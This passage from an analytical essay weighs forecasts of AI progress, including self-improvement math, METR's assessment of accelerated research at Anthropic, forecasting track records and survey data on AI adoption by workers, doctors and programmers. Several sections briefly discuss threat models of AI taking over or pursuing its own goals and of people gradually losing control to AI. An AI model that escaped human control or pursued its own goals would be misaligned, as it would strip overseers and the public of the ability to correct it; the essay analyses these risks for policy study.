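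*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters more for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on AI close to strong AGI, able to compete with people in almost every role. If progress stopped when AI could do half of a clerk's tasks, employers would still need clerks, and the government could still tax their wages. Much of Kasirzadeh's story requires only that criminals and governments make more use of deepfakes, hacking tools and surveillance that already exist in some form.

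### Whether an explosion is the right thing to argue about

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people who discuss AI safety may be concentrating on the wrong event. He says almost every such discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He summarises the evidence on both sides, but has become increasingly sceptical that this is the discussion people should be having.

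The school example gives one reason to agree with Smith. The finance minister would have the same reason not to build the school whether AI learned to do the pupils' future jobs in one explosive year or over twenty years of ordinary improvement. A government that prepared only for an explosion might relax if it saw good evidence that none was coming, even though its need for workers was still shrinking.

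Whether there is an explosion still matters, because it would affect how much time a government has and how far one company could get ahead of the rest. A parliament could probably rewrite its tax system in twenty years, but not in one. Smith's point is therefore a better reason to study other dangers too than to stop asking about an explosion.

Two days later, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defended the people who expect one, while remaining broadly sympathetic to their critics. He breaks the superintelligence view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction involves a direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed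 and scale but not the direction. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be weaker and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually.

Williams thinks the possibility of superintelligence should affect what governments and societies decide, even if the sceptics are mostly right. None of the sceptics' arguments is conclusive, so they have to accept that the superintelligence view could be true, and the consequences would be enormous if it were. Some skilled forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022, a group with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

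There is no conclusive argument against the superintelligence view, which is a good reason not to ignore it. How much a government should spend on superintelligence rather than on, say, warehouse inspections still depends on how likely superintelligence is and how much officials could achieve.

Williams's point about direction gives more support to people who study the middle range, because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion being likely. If AI is on course to do most of what people do, somebody should work out how taxes and elections will change along the way. But people who agree about where AI is heading may still disagree about what it will do to society. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could agree with Kulveit and colleagues about how capable AI will become, but disagree about whether anybody will need the former clerks.

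### Whether a middle position is coherent

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of attempts to find a middle ground between their essay and *AI 2027*. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they explain that the two essays rest on very different accounts of how technology changes society, so combining parts of each risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that their own view may already be the moderate position some readers want, since they seem to expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the subject.

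An analyst might mix different assumptions about how quickly organisations adopt AI. Suppose she predicts that AI will replace most claims clerks by 2030 because organisations will adopt it immediately, but also that governments needn't hurry because organisations always take decades to adopt anything. These predictions contradict each other unless she can explain why insurers would move so much faster than everyone else.

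In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument about slow adoption while doubting their safety argument about human control, or the reverse. Someone who agrees that AI will spread slowly but doubts that people can control it holds a position between the two essays.

Gradual disempowerment is also compatible with slow adoption. Government revenue from taxes on wages doesn't fall until employers replace workers, so if that takes thirty years, the political effects will take at least as long to develop fully. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about what happens once AI is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend much of their time directing AI and checking its work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make companies stop using people as checkers, because a company that waits for human approval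 will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't.

The law could determine which of them is right about a particular industry. If courts made insurers pay heavily for claims that AI wrongly refused, an insurer might find that human checkers saved it money. Without such a rule, it might dismiss the checkers as soon as the AI made fewer mistakes than they did. An analyst can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the speed of change and still expect the second outcome in some industries, though she would have to give up their confidence that people will stay in charge.

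### Whether the middle stage would last long enough to matter

Some people who hold the superintelligence view think the middle stage will be very brief. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived nine months after strong AGI, a parliament would hardly have time to notice that income tax revenue was falling.

Recent warnings have made this objection more pressing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano is known for expecting a relatively gradual path. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought the world economy, which now doubles in about 25 years, would first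 double within four years and only later within one. Even four years is far shorter than the two generations South Korea and Taiwan took to become democracies.

How long the stage lasts depends on how quickly AI can speed up its own development. An analyst who gives a 40% chance that it will last less than two years still thinks it will probably last longer, and that somebody should be ready for it. Gradual changes can also happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI after its invention, in a way that led to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

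The loss of bargaining power would also continue after superintelligence arrived. A government with an obedient superintelligence would need its citizens' taxes and soldiers even less than one with strong AGI. Work on keeping such a government answerable to the public would therefore be useful even if the middle stage lasted only nine months, provided people did it beforehand.

MIRI disputes the assumption that AI would be obedient. If superintelligence came within months and pursued its own goals, it would matter little whether the government had depended on taxes on wages or on AI profits. Someone who thinks this is the most likely outcome has good reason to study how to prevent it and leave the study of the tax system to others.

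## Whether superintelligence is near enough to matter for near-term predictions

How long the middle stage lasts depends on how soon strong AGI arrives and what follows it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay of November 2025, the *AI 2027* side agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, whenever AI takes over part of a job, some other bottleneck slows the rest, and industries hand over tasks slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in return that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal at all, and their framework would have failed or at least stopped being useful.

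Both sides have qualified their positions, which makes the dispute largely about timing. The *AI 2027* authors think AI may stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches the best people at most jobs well before it masters the last few. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI in isolation, but say their framework could still hold if strong AGI came more slowly, through use in the real world.

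The two sides hardly disagree about the next few years. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. They all thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs, strong AGI would probably not exist, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team only just agreed, since their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

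In November 2025, both camps could have accepted much the same forecast of insurers' hiring for 2028, but not for 2032. Kokotajlo thought strong AGI would probably have existed for two years by 2032, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

### When self-improvement accelerates

Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI does AI research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, but better AI can also do more work. Progress accelerates only if the AI's capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research each new improvement needs.

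The number r describes this race. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software quality here means how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research means all the research done so far. If r is 0.5, for example, researchers have to quadruple cumulative research to double quality.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing power is no constraint, and an AI that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month. Cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for quality to double, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI doing that research is now twice as productive, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

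2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | About 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | About 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. AI does all the research in every row, but the improvement takes three years in the first row and 27 in the last.

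The assumption about computing power matters a lot, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments are about equally important. In that model, if computing power stays fixed, doubling the AI's work raises total research by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of two. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is 1.26, so progress slows down. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

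Automating research could still matter enormously if r were too low for an explosion. A company that replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of fast AI ones might make much faster progress right after the switch, even if progress slowed from then on.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The *AI 2027* team used METR's measurements of coding tasks. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data that outsiders rarely see. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

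METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving by using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

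Progress could speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The argument for self-improvement depends on that guess, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

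*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. It also reports that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This is evidence that AI is helping people do research faster, but people are still doing essential parts of it.

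Anthropic had published its own figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimating that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. None of the work was fully autonomous.

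The rise since February is striking, but Anthropic used its own model to judge that model's work. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In September 2026, Narayanan made the related objection that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a process. An AI could write the code for a hundred experiments in a morning, but the team might still spend a month working out which results to believe.

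However, Anthropic also found that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so it may have been speeding up much of the rest too. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much help the researchers must be getting:

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI doubles the overall pace only by improving algorithms, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
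2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace, perhaps ten times in all.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The result is close to the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but both numbers are uncertain. People may be poor judges of how much faster they work, and the calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. The calculation shows that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output.

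### Other explanations for the faster progress

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts METR's interpretation and proposes a simpler one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks. Progress at Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training, a year later. If so, the later acceleration would be no better evidence of self-improvement than the earlier one, which nobody attributed to coding agents.

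The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. A company that has adopted a better training method should make progress at a new, steady pace, while one whose AI does more of the research each month should keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out, but those models might still fit a single change to a faster, steady pace, as nostalgebraist describes. METR had seen much more evidence than either of them when it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so its guess deserves more weight. Still, another year of data would test the two explanations better than further argument about the past year.

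OpenAI's figures raise a similar problem. Before a company teaches a chatbot to be useful, it trains a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published a version of this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

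On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't involve AI doing research. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it couldn't exploit before. This would also produce a sudden improvement, but progress would slow again once OpenAI had caught up.

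Pretraining loss measures only part of a model's capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of capability also show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's researchers hypothesise that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI got much better at pretraining in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

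### Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. On this view, better AI might do little more than offset the growing difficulty. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology.

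Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That part of his case is now weaker, because he published it in September and METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. His main argument concerns what would happen after full automation, which METR couldn't observe. He said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a useful way to separate the two issues. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He sees METR's findings as strong evidence that companies will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three steps and asks what the findings add to each:

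- Better AI does more research work. Davidson thinks this step is much stronger than he used to believe, because a fairly modest rise in benchmark scores seems to have brought a large increase in useful work.
- More research work produces more total research, unless a lack of computing power gets in the way. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry. But computing power could still limit the speedup to several times today's pace.
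- More research produces better AI. The findings suggest that this step is slightly stronger than he thought, partly because something other than AI made progress easier in late 2025.

Davidson concludes that the evidence for accelerating progress is real but that it "could still go either way". This seems right, because progress can speed up for a while even when r is low. While AI is still taking over tasks from people, the pace rises because each new model can do more of the work than the last. Once AI does every task, further acceleration depends on whether better AI can more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. Anthropic's staff still do essential parts of the work, so a doubling of pace in 2026 doesn't show which row of the table the company would be in once AI does all of it.

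### Who has forecast AI progress well

The people who make forecasts about the loop have also made many predictions that others can already check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 preliminary figures suggested about 75%. At 75%, events that fill nine months of the story take a year. They were grading their own work, but they averaged the results in a less flattering way than they could have.

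AI's contribution to software research at AI companies was one of the areas that lagged behind the scenario. This miss was important because that contribution drives the scenario's intelligence explosion. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

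Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Benjamin Todd, who writes about how soon AGI might arrive, compared several groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen months.

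| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Score on a very hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of coding task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
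| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which fits the same pattern. A single miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. A long series of misses in one direction is more worrying, though they may share one cause. Todd says his own early forecasts were too slow partly because he wasn't sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who expected a return to the older trend would have underestimated progress on almost every question about capabilities.

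This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't reach some capability for decades. It is a weaker reason to trust forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because a person could have got every row of the table right by extending the trend since 2024, without any opinion about what happens when AI does all the research. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

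### New discoveries in mathematics

Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Williams thinks this may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

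One year earlier, both sides of the joint essay had expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. Whether they were wrong depends on what counts as science and what counts as independent. The Riemann hypothesis is a poor test of independence because a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and mathematics, unlike most sciences, needs no experiments. Even so, AI has found answers that generations of experts had missed, which is most of what people usually mean by discovery. The prediction has failed for mathematics, but it could still prove right for the laboratory sciences.

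The miss counts against both camps, since they made the prediction together, but it is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. The *AI 2027* team said they only barely agreed with the essay's expectations for 2029, and the discoveries came sooner than either side expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Results in mathematics can't settle this, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct. A clear AI lead in forecasting would weaken their view more than any theorem has.

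### The latest dates, and what they mean for 2032

During 2025, the *AI 2027* team pushed back its forecast dates. Coding agents then improved faster than Kokotajlo expected. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones.

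METR's assessment changed the group's forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything (roughly, strong AGI) will arrive before 2028.

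They estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of their original scenario, although most other measures had been running behind it. They support the new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which give late 2027 and one mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the extrapolations depend on recent figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced them most. If nostalgebraist is right about why Anthropic's progress sped up, the case for 2027 loses much of its support.

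Other respected forecasters have brought their dates forward. Basu (2026), in *AI's great divergence*, reports that Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development continues at its current pace. These forecasters aren't fully independent either, since most had just read the same assessment.

Suppose the labour economist who is predicting how many claims clerks insurers will employ thinks *AI 2027* overstates the chance of strong AGI. If she halves the bottom of its range, 35%, she still gets about a 17% chance before 2028, and a higher one by 2032. She can safely ignore that chance when she predicts hiring for next spring, but not for 2032. Her 2032 forecast would be more informative if it gave one estimate for a world with strong AGI and another for a world without it, instead of a single number.

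She doesn't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to do this. Strong AGI could arrive by 2032 through steady progress, even if r is too low for self-improvement to keep accelerating. If r is high, superintelligence might follow within months, and her estimate for the world with strong AGI would have to cover that too. In either case, she would have to work out how much insurers could change in the few years between the new AI's arrival and 2032.

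## How fast AI capabilities turn into social change

How much insurers could change in those few years depends partly on how quickly they adopt the AI they can already buy. Surveys now measure this several times a year, but the two camps are no closer to agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that each side seemed to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence came out.

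People disagree about how fast AI will change society partly because they use "adoption" for four different things: access, frequency, intensity and reorganisation. A claims clerk has access if she can open a chatbot at her desk. Frequency is how often she opens it, and intensity is how much of her work she does with it. Reorganisation means that her insurer changes who does what because of the AI, for instance by no longer asking a second clerk to check simple claims. Access can spread across a country in a week, because a company only has to release a product. Reorganisation is slower because it takes meetings, retraining and sometimes a new law. People who expect fast change tend to cite access, while those who expect slow change tend to cite intensity.

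Narayanan and Kapoor complain most about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. They think it mainly counts curious people trying something new, and point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Two months is also too short for anyone to change how they work. But they accept that AI feels faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s, computers were expensive and connections were slow, so people had years to get used to the internet. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

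### The 2024 survey and the figures for 2026

An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised the small share of hours, which implied that AI had raised labour productivity by less than 1%. The survey's economists had also found that generative AI was spreading faster than personal computers had, which only 20% of people used after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this comparison ignored how many hours people used each technology, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot.

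Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project thought the low price was no reason to discount the figures, since a technology that spreads quickly because it is cheap has still spread quickly. They predicted that the hours would rise fast and pointed out that people's spending on AI was already rising fast.

The same team of economists has repeated the survey every quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) give the newer results, in which the 2024 starting figure is somewhat higher than in the early reports.

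| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Mid-to-late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The time savings are workers' own estimates. Averaged over all workers, 2.2% comes to about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

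The share of work hours in which AI assists rose by about half in less than two years, or roughly 28% a year. Both camps can find support in this growth, because two years of data are too few to tell whether it is exponential or linear. If the share keeps growing at 28% a year, it will reach a quarter of all work hours around the start of 2032. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it won't reach a quarter until 2041.

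A single poll can show AI use to be high or low, depending on the measure. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reported that half of them used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 30% of workers who use AI on the job hadn't used it in the previous week. Among those who had, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours.

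Measured adoption also depends on whether researchers survey firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI, but about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. Both figures could be right, because a simple share of firms counts a bakery with four staff as much as a bank, and some employees use chatbots that their employer never bought.

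Reorganised work is the hardest of the four to measure. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest, with a July survey of 1,106 workers. A fifth of them said AI now did at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This changes who does the work, but AI usually did only part of a task, and about one in six tasks took longer with AI than before. Staff at an insurer may also stop passing small jobs to one another while its departments and sign-off rules stay the same as in 2020.

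The St. Louis Fed's economists describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although researchers had predicted 61% based on what the technology could do. Privacy rules and the cost of mistakes seem to explain such gaps, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Special education teachers, who have more freedom to decide how they work, use AI at about twice the predicted rate. The survey also found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so its use could deepen for years even if AI stopped improving.

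### Doctors and their chatbots

In 2025 the two camps disagreed about whether doctors had already handed important decisions to AI. Alexander, a doctor himself, cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and thought the figure matched what he saw among his colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred an American Medical Association survey, which also found that most doctors used AI, but that many used it to write up dictated notes. Only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor thought even this use was reasonable, because unreliable AI can still catch a doctor's errors, and malpractice law discourages doctors from simply obeying it.

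Newer data have made both arguments out of date. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of doctors used AI for at least one purpose. (The AMA's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who knew their practice had AI but didn't use it themselves.) The share using it to help with diagnosis had risen only to 17%, but the share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care had tripled to 39%.

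A much larger study in October 2026 examined what 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners typed into OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). About 52% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own speciality. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasted the service's rapid uptake with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government intervened.

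Alexander was right that doctors would bring AI into serious decisions without waiting for their hospitals to organise it. But the study doesn't show that they let AI make those decisions, and it didn't measure what happened to patients. The clinicians asked 270 million questions in two and a half years, an average of about 284 each. A doctor can take advice this often while the hospital's staffing, procedures and legal responsibilities stay the same.

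### Software engineering as the leading case

AI has advanced further in programming than in other professional work, programmers have adopted it unusually quickly, and few regulations limit its use there. If AI is about to replace professionals, software engineers should be among the first it replaces.

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to sell shares that Claude writes about 90% of its code (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Engineers also used AI that year for jobs that companies once avoided. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the software behind its coding agent as 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust, a project it couldn't have taken on without AI agents. The work took about fourteen and a half weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime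 to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Engineer's Codex reported that the engineer who led most of the work estimated it would once have taken a team a year or two. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes a similar project in which one engineer, supervising Claude, converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

These are extraordinary feats, but rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well. The old program shows most of what the new one should do, and engineers can run both to see whether they behave the same way. A team building a claims system from scratch, however, has to find out what the insurer wants, and the insurer may not know.

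Writing code has always been only part of a software engineer's job. A 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that most engineering consists of the other work. They compare engineering to a sandwich, in which engineers decide what to build, write it, then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has squeezed the middle layer, they say, but the outer two still need people who understand the software and the business.

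Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tested how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied. The most advanced kind can work on a task unsupervised.

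| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved batches of changes | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and his colleagues explain the gap with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. A simplified version has just two steps, coding by AI and review by people, that matter equally and both start at 1:

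output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from an estimate of how hard it is to replace human effort with more AI output. Doubling the coding raises output by 21%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%, because people would still review at the old speed. If AI also doubled the speed of review, output would double, so the limit lasts only as long as people remain the slow step.

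Users have benefited even less than the release figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but people didn't spend more time or attention on newly launched apps in any of the four, judging by ratings and downloads. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, such as an insurer's claims system.

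Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cover some of that missing work. They used records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised code output by 30%, but had no statistically significant effect on how many software tasks the firms finished. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. They also found no clear effect on jobs, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of as much as 13.8%.

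Anthropic's gains also shrink between writing code and improving models. According to the company's filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Research also depends on computing power, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

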